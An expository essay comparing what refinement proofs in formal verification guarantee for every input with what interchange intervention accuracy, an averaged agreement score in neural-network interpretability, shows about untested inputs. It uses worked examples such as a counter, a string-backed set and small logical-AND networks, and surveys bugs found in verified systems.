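# What Refinement Proofs and Interchange Intervention Accuracy Establish About Untested Inputs

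## Two ways to show that a simple description fits a complex system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the inner workings of trained neural networks as algorithms a person can follow. Researchers in both fields check whether a simple description is true of a complex system. In verification, they can do this with a refinement proof, which establishes that the program never does anything its description forbids. In interpretability, they often report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of cases in which a network and a proposed algorithm agree when researchers swap internal states between inputs.

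People want refinement proofs and interchange intervention accuracy for much the same reason. If a simple description fits a complex system, they can reason about the description instead of the system. A developer who relies on a verified program can read its description and skip its code. A researcher with an algorithm that describes a network well would like to use it to predict the network's behavior, including on inputs that nobody has run. Whether predictions for those untested inputs are justified depends largely on what kind of agreement the researcher has established.

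### A set of letters stored as a string

Suppose a program keeps a set of characters and lets a user add a character, remove one, or check whether one is present. The specification describes what should happen in each case in terms of mathematical sets. Computer memory holds only data, so the programmer has to represent the set with something that can be stored. The version in MIT's *Abstraction Functions & Rep Invariants* (2024), a reading for a course on software construction, keeps the characters in a string. The code that handles the string is the implementation.

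An abstraction function maps a detailed state to the high-level state it represents. The idea goes back to Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972). Here the function maps a string to the set of characters in it. The strings "ac" and "ca" both represent the set {a, c}, since a set has no order. The string "abbc" represents no set, because the programmer has ruled out repeated characters. The code that removes a character can therefore stop at the first match.

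When the code adds "b" to the string "ac", it produces "acb", which the abstraction function maps to {a, b, c}. Applying the abstraction function to "ac" first gives {a, c}, and adding "b" to that set, as the specification prescribes, also gives {a, b, c}. Verifying the program requires showing that these two results match for every legal string and every operation, because users may chain operations in any order.

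Suppose the programmer forgot to check whether a character is already there before adding it. Adding "a" to "ac" then gives "aca". Every question about membership still gets the right answer, but removing "a" deletes only the first one and leaves "ca", when according to the specification the set should now be {c}. A tester who never adds a character twice will see the program agree with the specification every time, but someone attempting the proof will get stuck, because adding "a" to the legal string "ac" produces a string that the abstraction function does not map to anything.

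Programs that run for a long time need a definition that covers whole executions. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) models an execution as a sequence of states, called a behaviour. It also treats the detailed program as a specification, which implements the simpler one if every behaviour that satisfies the detailed specification also satisfies the simpler one. Proofs of this use a refinement mapping, which extends Hoare's abstraction function from single results to running systems. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) describes it as a map from detailed states to high-level states that also takes steps to steps and behaviours to permitted behaviours. The simpler specification may allow behaviours that the detailed program never produces. For example, if a specification asks for any member of the set, code that always returns the first character of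 the string satisfies it.

Such proofs exist for systems that people use. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware for all other programs), state that the C code of its verified configurations behaves precisely as specified. The proof can cover an unlimited number of executions because it is split into obligations about single steps.

### A network that adds three numbers

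A neural network is a long calculation whose constants come from training, not from a programmer. Researchers can read and overwrite any intermediate number in it, but they lack an explanation of those numbers in terms a person can use.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains its method with a network that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and returns their sum. We assume that the network always gets the sum right, but we don't know how. A person would probably add the first two numbers and then add the third, and perhaps the network does the same.

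To test the guess, the researcher writes it as a high-level model, a small causal model with a few variables and a rule for computing each one. Here, one variable holds the partial sum of the first two numbers, another holds a copy of the third, and the output is their total. The researcher then chooses an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable to a part of the network's internal state, such as a group of neurons. The partial sum might be at one location in the middle of the network and the third number at another. The alignment is also a hypothesis, and in a real study the researcher would search through many candidates.

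The experiment is the interchange intervention, which needs two inputs. The model processes the base input, here (1, 2, 3), and the researcher copies an internal value from the source input, here (4, 5, 6). In the high-level model, the base input has the partial sum 1 + 2 = 3 and the output 6, and the source input has the partial sum 4 + 5 = 9. Replacing the base input's partial sum with 9 and adding its third number, 3, gives the output 12.

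The researcher then does the same to the network. They run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity at the location aligned with the partial sum, then run it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite the activity at that location with the recording. If the network returns 12, it matches the high-level model on this pair. An output of 12 is informative because the two inputs add up to 6 and 15. The output would have stayed at 6 if the rest of the network ignored the location, and it would have been 15 if the location carried the whole total and nothing else mattered.

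Finding the partial sum inside the network doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers look for such information with probes, small models that they train to read it off a network's internal state. Geiger and colleagues construct an adding network with three internal numbers: the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and a copy of the third. Its output depends only on the second of these numbers. A probe would find the partial sum with perfect accuracy, but overwriting the partial sum with 9 would leave the output at 6.

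A success with 12 is only one observation. In a plain-language account of the method, the Stanford AI Lab calls such a match a piece of evidence and treats the correspondence as shown only if the two models agree on all inputs.

### The same test in both fields

The string program and the adding network must pass the same kind of test. Mapping to the high level and then acting should give the same result as acting first and then mapping. The action is an operation such as adding a letter for the program, and an interchange intervention for the network.

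*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) states the condition in general form. A high-level model is an exact abstraction of a detailed model if, for every permitted intervention on the detailed model, carrying out the intervention and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the high-level model. One of the paper's examples is computer hardware that operates on bits of memory, with assembly code as a less detailed but still fully precise description of the same process. The paper also shows that abstract interpretation, a long-established framework for analysing programs, is a special case of its theory. The comparison with software verification is therefore more than a loose analogy, at least for exact abstraction.

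For the string program, the programmer decides what each string means and can write that map down beside the code. Nobody made such a decision for a trained network, so researchers build the map from the network's own runs. The activity at the aligned location on the input (4, 5, 6) counts as "9", because the partial sum in the high-level model is 9 on that input. Activity that no input produces gets no meaning, just as "abbc" had none. If two inputs with different partial sums produced identical activity at that location, the map would be inconsistent and exact abstraction would fail.

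### Every case, or the average case

A refinement proof supports a universal claim, one about every input and every execution. Exact abstraction is also a universal claim, about every pair of base and source inputs. Swapping internal states can establish it when the problem is small enough for a computer to try every pair. The adding network has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs to check for each variable, which a computer can do easily. Geiger and colleagues give a smaller example, a network they built by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike (both matching or both mismatched). With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs. Their code verifies that the network and the simple description agree under all the permitted interventions.

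There are often too many pairs of inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^300 passages of 100 words, and even more pairs of passages. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022), which defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), notes that researchers therefore often evaluate a random sample of pairs. The resulting IIA is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. It supports a claim about the average over the distribution the pairs came from.

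That is a weaker result than exact abstraction because the researcher has tested only some of the pairs, and the models may disagree on some of those. A score of 100 percent on a sample means the models agree on every tested pair, but they may still disagree on the others.

Scores below 100 percent are normal and can occur even when all the network's ordinary answers are correct. In the same 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that computes logical "and" correctly on all four possible inputs. When they swap its internal values, its output matches that of the obvious high-level model in 26 of 32 cases, an accuracy of 81.25 percent. This is an advantage of the method over ordinary testing, which would have found no fault.

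The paper acknowledges that perfect accuracy is rare for large networks. It still claims that higher accuracy gives researchers more "license to reason about the high-level causal model" in place of the network itself, so a score of 99 percent gives more license than a score of 95 percent.

This is reasonable as a statement about typical cases. If a researcher draws another pair from the same distribution as the sample, a higher accuracy does mean better odds that the two models will agree on it. But people who want to reason about the high-level model usually care about other inputs too. The Stanford AI Lab motivates the measure by pointing to the limits of ordinary tests when developers deploy a model in unfamiliar contexts, where inputs are likely to differ from those in the evaluation. It lists "Is it safe to deploy?" among the questions explanations should help answer. An average over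 sampled pairs is an odd way to answer that question unless something further connects the sample to the inputs that matter.

The license claim therefore needs testing against rare inputs, which the sampling distribution seldom or never produces; adversarial inputs, which someone chooses because they cause trouble; and inputs from a changed distribution, where the mix of cases in use differs from the mix in the test.

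The faulty string program illustrates the difference between agreeing with a specification on average and agreeing on every input. Suppose a tester draws user sessions at random, and in one session out of a hundred the user adds a letter twice, removes it and then looks it up. The program and specification agree in 99 percent of sessions, but a user who does this gets a wrong answer every time. An attacker who has found the fault can trigger it in every session. If other software starts to use the program and routinely adds letters twice before removing them and looking them up, agreement may drop from 99 percent to almost zero, even though the code hasn't changed.

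## How a refinement proof covers every input and execution

A refinement proof covers executions of any length by showing that the program starts in a correct state and that each step from a correct state leads to a correct state.

### From single steps to whole executions

The exact conditions come from Abadi and Lamport, whose 1988 report appeared as a journal article in 1991. They divide a system's state into a part that users can see and an internal part that they can't. Only the visible behaviour has to be one that the specification allows. To prove that it always is, Abadi and Lamport look for an abstraction function f that meets four conditions:

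1. f leaves the visible part of the state as it is.
2. f maps every initial state of the implementation to an initial state of the specification.
3. Whenever the implementation can step from a state s to a state t, either the specification can step from f(s) to f(t), or f(s) and f(t) are the same state.
4. Every behaviour of the implementation, seen through f, meets the specification's requirements about what must eventually happen.

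The third condition is the main reason the proof covers every input and execution. Its second half allows the implementation to take steps that change nothing at the high level, such as rearranging its memory. Abadi and Lamport count inputs as part of the state, so inputs need no separate treatment. For example, if the state records which keys a user is pressing, the third condition has to hold for every combination of keys.

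Induction extends this to whole executions. The first state is correct by condition 2. If the first n states of an execution map to something the specification allows, so do the first n + 1, because condition 3 covers every possible next step. Therefore no execution can contain a wrong step.

A program that freezes right after starting would satisfy the first three conditions, since it never takes a wrong step. Abadi and Lamport therefore distinguish safety properties, which rule out bad events, from liveness properties, which require good events to happen eventually. The fourth condition deals with liveness and applies to entire behaviours, not just pairs of states. Some verification methods leave it out.

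### A counter that stores its tens separately

Suppose the specification is a counter, a whole number n that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step. The implementation stores two numbers, q for the tens and r for the ones. The abstraction function maps them to n = 10q + r, so the state (4, 7) represents 47.

The program starts at (0, 0). If r is below 9, it adds 1 to r. If r is 9, it adds 1 to q and sets r back to 0.

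The initial states correspond, because 10 × 0 + 0 = 0. For the steps, there are two cases to check:

- If r is below 9, the new state is (q, r + 1), which represents 10q + (r + 1) = (10q + r) + 1.
- If r is 9, the new state is (q + 1, 0), which represents 10(q + 1) + 0 = 10q + 10 = (10q + 9) + 1.

In both cases the number goes up by exactly 1, as the specification requires. Neither calculation depends on the value of q, so the two together cover infinitely many states.

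The proof also relies on r always lying between 0 and 9, because the program has no rule for a state such as (3, 12). A fact like this, true at the start and preserved by every step, is called an invariant. This one holds because r starts at 0, the first case raises it to at most 9, and the second case returns it to 0.

The counter never needs the option of leaving the high-level state unchanged, but a slightly different program would. Suppose the code always adds 1 to r and does the carry in a separate step. From (4, 9) it goes to (4, 10) and then to (5, 0). Both represent 50, so the carry changes the stored numbers but not the count. If the specification requires the count to keep rising, we must also prove the fourth condition, which is easy here because the program never does two carries in a row.

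### A fault in one state out of ten billion

Now suppose the original program contains a stray line that makes the carry set q to 0 instead of adding 1 when q is 999,999. The state (999,999, 9) represents 9,999,999. The next state should represent 10,000,000, but the program goes to (0, 0), which represents 0.

Attempting the proof exposes this fault. The case where r is below 9 goes through as before. When r is 9, the proof now splits into two cases because the code treats one value of q differently. For that value, the proof requires 0 to equal 10,000,000. A proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a formal proof) would reject the proof, and the unproved case would identify the faulty state.

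A test that starts at 0 and counts to a million never gets near the fault. Tests from random starting states would almost surely miss it too. With q anywhere from 0 to 999,999,999, there are ten billion such states, and the program takes a wrong step from only one of them. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

The program agrees with its specification on 99.99999999 percent of these states, but every counter that starts at 0 and runs long enough will reach the faulty state. A tester who read the code would probably notice the number 999,999 and try it, but random sampling would find the faulty state only by chance.

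### Correct programs with no abstraction function

A proof can fail for a correct program because no suitable abstraction function exists. In one of Abadi and Lamport's examples, the specification describes a three-bit clock that displays only its lowest bit, and a program implements it by displaying 0 and 1 in turn. The display is correct, but no abstraction function can compute all three bits of the clock from the lowest one.

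The remedy is a history variable, which records past steps without affecting what the program does. In another example, the specification chooses all ten values before displaying any, while the program chooses each value as it displays it. An abstraction function would have to supply values that the program hasn't chosen yet. Abadi and Lamport introduced prophecy variables for such cases, which are roughly history variables with past and future exchanged.

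They prove that adding these two kinds of variables to a correct implementation always makes a refinement mapping possible, provided the specifications meet three technical conditions. Manolios later proved a comparable result without those conditions by setting up refinement differently. These theorems guarantee that a mapping exists, but people still have to find it.

### Which properties carry down

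Once the proof is complete, anything true of every behaviour the specification allows is also true of the implementation, seen through the abstraction function. The specified counter never goes down, so 10q + r never goes down either. This applies only to properties of the high-level state, so r alone can still go down, as it does from 9 to 0 at every carry.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the kernel's C code refines its specification. So if we prove that one condition holds after an operation of the specification whenever another held before it, the same is true of the C code.

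A program can refine a specification without keeping all of its properties. The exceptions are properties that concern what a system could do, or how its executions compare. Suppose a specification lets a program return any digit. A program that always returns 7 satisfies it, but loses the property that every digit is possible. A program that returns the last digit of a user's password also satisfies it, even though an arbitrary digit would have revealed nothing. Secrecy therefore needs a separate proof. The seL4 developers later produced one for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, although NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where they worked, notes that it doesn't cover leaks through timing.

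### Why refinement proofs can be chained

Suppose a programmer also stores q as two numbers, p and s, with q = 10p + s. A second proof shows that this pair behaves like q. Substituting one formula into the other gives n = 100p + 10s + r, and nobody has to redo the proof about n. The middle description allows every behaviour of the most detailed program, and the specification allows every behaviour that the middle description allows.

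A chain of fifty refinement proofs covers every input and execution, just as a single proof does. With rates of agreement, the guarantee weakens as links are added. If two links each hold in 99 percent of cases, the top and bottom of the chain are guaranteed to agree in only 98 percent. With fifty such links, they may disagree in as many as half of all cases.

Klein and colleagues use a chain of two proofs to connect three layers of seL4. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does, the executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds the details of memory. Each layer settles choices that the layer above leaves open. For example, when the kernel chooses which thread (a task) gets the processor next, the abstract specification allows any thread that is ready to run, or none. The executable specification fixes a search through queues in order of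 priority, and the C code carries out that search with pointers and arrays.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the chain from the C code down to the binary that the processor runs, without having to change the earlier proofs.

### What it took to verify seL4

The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including nine spent on general tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years, because much of the groundwork now exists.

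Establishing invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the proof linking seL4's two specifications. The kernel needed more than 150 invariants, compared with one for the counter, and many of them depend on each other. One requires that if an object in memory refers to a second object, there is a way to get back from the second to the first.

Invariants also make some changes take a lot of work, since every operation has to preserve all of them. Adding a simple system call (a request programs make to the kernel) required less than a week of extra proof work. But changing how the kernel handles access rights took about a person-year, even though it affected less than 5 percent of the code.

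The proof covers any program that might run on the kernel, whether well written, buggy or malicious, because the model lets user programs change the memory they can access in any way. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, a badly formed request can't make the kernel crash or enter an infinite loop.

Student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and even simple mistakes could often crash the kernel or create a security hole. In one place, the code tested for 0 to see whether no interrupt was waiting, although the hardware signals this with 255. The kernel had seen only light use by then, so these counts show how many defects can survive ordinary use, but not how proof compares with a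 thorough testing campaign.

### Bugs in verified software

A refinement proof relates two mathematical descriptions, so people still have to make sure that the specification describes the right behavior and that the model of the program and its surroundings matches reality. Two teams of researchers have searched for bugs in verified software, and their findings give some idea of how often the specification or the model is wrong.

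Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers on random C programs generated by their tool, Csmith. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If one executable's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested mistranslated at least one valid program without warning.

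One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had verified most of the translation. The researchers found bugs in it too, but none in the stage that optimises the code, where all the other compilers had some. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert's development version for about six years of processor time, and it was the only compiler in which they could no longer find a wrong translation. This is strong evidence that the proof was effective, though random testing also has gaps. For example, Csmith's programs contained no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers.

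Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several machines. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and running it with a tool that duplicates and reorders network messages and makes disk operations fail. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools, and two in specifications.

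Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the three systems' protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, in more than eight months of searching. Users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing these counts directly, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and they were the part of the three systems that the proofs covered.

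### What a proof leaves open

Code outside the proof is the most obvious gap. Six of CompCert's wrong translations came from its unverified front end, which reads the source code. In one, the compiled program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1, and returned false when the correct result is always true. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

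In Verdi, a client could put a line break inside a request and make the server carry out a second command. Unverified code split the request in two before it reached the verified part of the server, which then handled both commands correctly. Attackers can look for flaws like this in unverified code, so a proof protects only the parts of a system it covers.

The tools that check the proof can also fail. A build tool for IronFleet did not detect crashes of the underlying prover, so when the prover crashed, the build tool accepted any program, even one containing a plainly false statement.

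The seL4 developers publish the remaining assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that run only when the machine starts. In 2009 the developers also had to trust the compiler. They no longer do on some types of processor, because an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output. The developers warn that not every proved property is available on every platform and configuration.

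A proof may also rest on an inaccurate model of the machine. The counter proof treats q as a whole number of any size. If a computer stores q in 32 bits, its largest possible value is 4,294,967,295, and the next carry typically returns it to 0. This is the same fault as the stray line, but it comes from a hardware limit that the proof ignored. Klein and colleagues avoid this fault by using 32-bit numbers even in their abstract specification, so readers can see the limit there.

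Two of the bugs in verified software were of this kind. CompCert's model of one processor left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler produced instructions that the processor couldn't represent. The assembler, a later stage of translation, rejected them. In Verdi, a server crashed when another machine tried to catch up after falling more than 500,000 requests behind. The code generated from the verified program ran out of a type of memory that the proof treated as unlimited. Small tests would have missed the Verdi bug, just as they miss the fault in the counter.

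The specification can be wrong or incomplete too. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic could call their result a proof that the kernel has exactly the bugs of its specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the C code in the same notation, and easier to reason about. That makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Fonseca and colleagues noticed that IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. They disabled duplicate filtering by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee that requests would run only once. A user therefore couldn't rely on the proof to ensure that, for example, a payment went through only once.

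Finally, a proof covers only the inputs and conditions that meet its precondition. Removing a letter from the string works only if the string has no repeated letters. A compiler's proof applies only to programs that have a defined meaning. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds of behaviour that leave a C program without one, such as adding 1 to the largest number that a signed integer can hold. The C standard allows a compiler to treat x + 1 as always greater than x and also to return the smallest possible number when a program adds 1 to the largest, and some compilers do both.

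Chapar's algorithms were designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. As a result, an old update could arrive a second time and overwrite a newer one. The developers correctly answered that their guarantee holds as long as communication works as the proof assumes, but UDP doesn't ensure this.

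## What interchange intervention accuracy averages over

Unlike a refinement proof, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) gives only an average. To interpret it, we need to know which cases the researcher averaged over and what they counted as a success.

### From all pairs to a chosen distribution

In their 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues define IIA for one high-level variable at a time. They include every ordered pair of base and source inputs, so with N possible inputs,

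IIA = (number of pairs on which the outputs match) / N²

Researchers usually estimate this from a sample, and the size of the sample limits how precisely they know the true figure.

The 2022 definition gives every pair the same weight. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues drop that restriction and average over any probability distribution on the permitted interventions. We will call it the sampling distribution, P. For each intervention i, let d(i) be 0 if the network and the high-level model give the same output, and 1 if they don't. The failure rate, written ε, is then

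ε = the sum of P(i) × d(i) over all permitted interventions i

and IIA is 1 − ε. An intervention that P never produces can fail without changing ε at all. An IIA of 1 therefore establishes exact abstraction only if P gives every permitted intervention some probability.

If P always makes the base and source the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is just ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs on which the network and the high-level model agree. If a researcher instead draws the base and source independently from the adding network's 1,000 inputs, only one pair in 1,000 consists of an input and itself. IIA could then arithmetically be 99.9 percent even if the two models disagreed on every input run without a swap. This is a good reason to report ordinary accuracy next to IIA, as many studies do.

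### Six failures in a network that is always right

The tiny network that computes logical "and" is small enough to check by hand. Its two inputs x and y are 1 for True and 0 for False, and it computes two internal numbers:

H₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y

H₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y

It answers True if H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1. A sum of exactly 1 counts as False.

| Input | H₁ | H₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
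| (True, True) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| (True, False) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| (False, True) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
| (False, False) | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

All four answers are correct. The high-level model has one variable that copies the first input and another that copies the second, and it answers True if both are True. The alignment assigns the first variable to H₁ and the second to H₂, which seems sensible because H₁ depends mostly on x and H₂ mostly on y.

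Now swap the first variable. The high-level model takes the first value from the source and the second from the base, so it predicts True for four of the 16 ordered pairs. The network adds H₁ from the source to H₂ from the base:

| Source | Base | Sum | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | (True, True) | 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 | True |
| (True, True) | (False, True) | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | False |
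| (True, False) | (True, True) | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | False |
| (True, False) | (False, True) | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | False |

Three of the four fail. In the other 12 pairs, the high-level model predicts False, and the network also outputs False because its sum never exceeds 0.60. Swapping the second variable produces the same sums and three more failures. The total is six failures in 32 interventions, which gives an IIA of 81.25 percent.

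The network fails because each internal number contains a little of the other input. On (True, True), the two main contributions add up to only 0.95, so the total passes 1 only with both small contributions of 0.05 each. A swap can remove one or both of them.

The average hides how uneven this result is. By our own calculation, the network is right in all 24 cases where the high-level model predicts False but in only two of the eight where it predicts True. A network that always answered False would score 75 percent. Both successes on True come from swapping (True, True) with itself, which changes nothing. In all 24 swaps between two different inputs, this network answers False, so on those swaps it behaves the same as the network that always answers False.

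The score also depends on the rule for ties. In four of the six failures, the sum is exactly at the threshold of 1, so the score would be 93.75 percent if a sum of 1 counted as True.

Geiger and colleagues then train the network for a single step on one of the failed swaps. The weights shift slightly, all 32 interventions succeed, and the four ordinary answers stay the same.

### Which swaps go into the average

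We can keep the original network and alignment and change only the way we draw the swaps. The scores below are our own calculations.

| Swaps in the average | IIA | Score of a network that always answers False |
|---|---|---|
| All 32, equally weighted | 81.25% | 75% |
| Only those between two different inputs | 75% | 75% |
| Half with True predicted, half with False | 62.5% | 50% |
| Only those that change the high-level model's output | 50% | 50% |

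None of these methods is wrong, though the last two make it much harder for a network to score well without following the algorithm. A reader who sees only one of the figures, 81 percent or 50 percent, can't know that both describe the same network.

Researchers sometimes drop inputs that the network gets wrong, because they want to explain how it succeeds. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to the inputs that remain. Suppose the network answers 90 percent of inputs correctly, and the researcher draws the base and source independently and keeps a pair only if the network gets both right. About 81 percent of pairs remain. An IIA of 99 percent on those pairs is compatible with an IIA anywhere from 80 to 99 percent on all pairs.

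An IIA score also applies only to particular high-level variables at a particular location in the network. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike. They tested several high-level models, all of which give the right answer on every ordinary input. One model, which computes separately whether the objects in each pair match, reached an IIA of 100 percent in the network's first layer but only 50 percent in the third, the level expected from guessing. Another, which only stores the first object and computes the rest in the final step, scored about 50 percent at every location tested.

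When a high-level model has several variables, the researcher must also decide whether to swap one variable or several at a time. The hand-built network for three shapes has 6,561 possible swaps for each of its two variables, and 531,441 that replace both variables, each from a separate source. If we drew uniformly from all of these, almost 98 percent of the draws would be double swaps, and we would learn very little from the score about swapping one variable alone.

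### What counts as a match

A language model returns a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers usually count a match if the network's most likely token is the one the high-level model predicts (Tanyel and Ayvaz 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?*). The swap therefore counts as a success whether the network gives that token a probability of 30 percent or 99 percent, as long as no other token scores higher.

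Their own test is looser. It counts a swap as a success when the network gives the expected answer a higher probability than the answer for the base input, even if a third token is more likely than both. This is a sensible way to find out whether the swap moved the network's output toward the expected answer, but it doesn't show that the network would produce that answer.

### How freely the researcher fits the alignment

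Of all these choices, the alignment probably does the most to change the meaning of a high score. Early studies assigned each high-level variable to a group of neurons. That can fail for a trivial reason, which Geiger and colleagues illustrate with another network for logical "and". Its two internal numbers are the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

H₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y

H₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y

This time the network answers True if the sum is greater than 1.8, and it gets all four inputs right. But with the base (False, True) and the source (True, True), swapping H₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers False where the high-level model predicts True. If we first rotate the internal state back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are exactly x and y. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of about 1.88, so the network answers True.

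Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for such rotations automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs the high-level model predicts. For the network that compares two pairs of objects, the best alignment they found by searching through groups of neurons scored 60 percent in the first layer. The group of neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 73 percent, and the learned rotation scored 100 percent. These scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the data used for fitting, so they somewhat overstate how well the alignments work.

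Researchers want this freedom because a network may not keep each variable in its own neurons. But more freedom also makes a high score easier to get. In the network that scored 81.25 percent, H₁ and H₂ together determine x and y, because we can solve the two equations. If we allow any reversible linear recoding, we can align the high-level variables with the recovered x and y. Swapping x then puts the network in exactly the state it would have on an ordinary input with that x, and it gets every ordinary input right. All 32 interventions therefore succeed, and the score rises from 81.25 to 100 percent without any change to the network.

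That argument used hardly anything about the network except that it keeps the information in its inputs and answers correctly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. If researchers allow any reversible recoding of each layer, however complicated, they can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, and the two will agree on every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

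- The inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every possible output can still be reached from every layer.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third are idealisations, but the researchers argue that language models come close to meeting them.

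The theorem establishes that an alignment exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore searched for alignments of three kinds, using individual neurons, rotations, or reversible neural networks, which can learn complicated recodings. One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. With the most flexible alignments, IIA was 100 percent on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. On the task with two pairs of objects, IIA was over 80 percent for an untrained network, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

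These scores come from examples held out from fitting, so the alignments had not merely memorised their training data. Such a test shows that an alignment works on new pairs from the same distribution, but it can't show whether the accuracy comes from the network or from the alignment. With an untrained network, it has to come mostly from the alignment.

Some high IIA scores are still informative. Some alignments failed even with the extra flexibility. The model that stores the first object stayed at about 50 percent, apparently because the recoding network was too small. With rotations, the results also tracked what the language model had learned, and for the largest model in the study they came close to perfect agreement only once it was fully trained. Geiger and colleagues likewise found that rotations couldn't raise the score on small random networks, although they could when the hidden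 layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A high score from a rotation is therefore better evidence than the same score from a flexible recoding, particularly if an untrained network scores much lower under the same procedure.

Restricting alignments to rotations assumes that networks store information linearly, but there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and don't claim to have a principled way of choosing how flexible alignments should be.

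### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even a simple linear alignment can produce effects that the network doesn't produce by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz noticed that in published results, copying a learned part of an internal state often changes the output more than copying the entire state. In one case, copying a single learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8 percent on a scale where copying the whole state scores 100. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state.

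Copying part of a change can raise the output more than copying all of it, because the part left out may lower the output. Suppose the output is the sum of two internal numbers, and going from the base to the source raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. If we instead copy only the part of the change that lies along a direction halfway between the change itself and the direction in which the output rises fastest, the first number goes up by 0.854. The second goes up by 0.354, even though the two inputs don't differ in it. The output therefore rises by 1.207, and the part of the change we left out would have lowered it by 0.207.

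Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. The usual training objective for distributed alignment search rewards larger effects and so tends to pick out such parts. They replaced it with an objective whose target is the effect of changing the whole input, and tested this at the last state before the output in fourteen language models. Most of the excess disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from the objective rather than from the networks.

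IIA has the same problem, though it is harder to see because a swap that is just large enough to change the answer and one that overshoots by a factor of three each count as one success. But suppose copying the whole state at a location produces the expected answer in 80 cases out of 100, and copying a learned part of it does so in 95. In at least 15 cases, the learned part succeeded where the whole state failed. Those cases are poor evidence about how the network works. Sutter and colleagues saw something similar when linear alignments reached a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, and they suggest that the alignment may have learned the task.

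The score for copying the whole state is easy to report because it requires no training, but it is a fair comparison only when the high-level model predicts the source input's own answer. In the adding network, copying the whole state from (4, 5, 6) would give 15, whereas correctly swapping the partial sum gives 12.

### The average and the worst case

We can summarise agreement by the worst case instead of an average, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) do in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. They measure the distance between the high-level model's prediction and the detailed model's behaviour, and take the largest distance over all permitted interventions and all circumstances. If this maximum is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α, and the abstraction is exact when α is 0.

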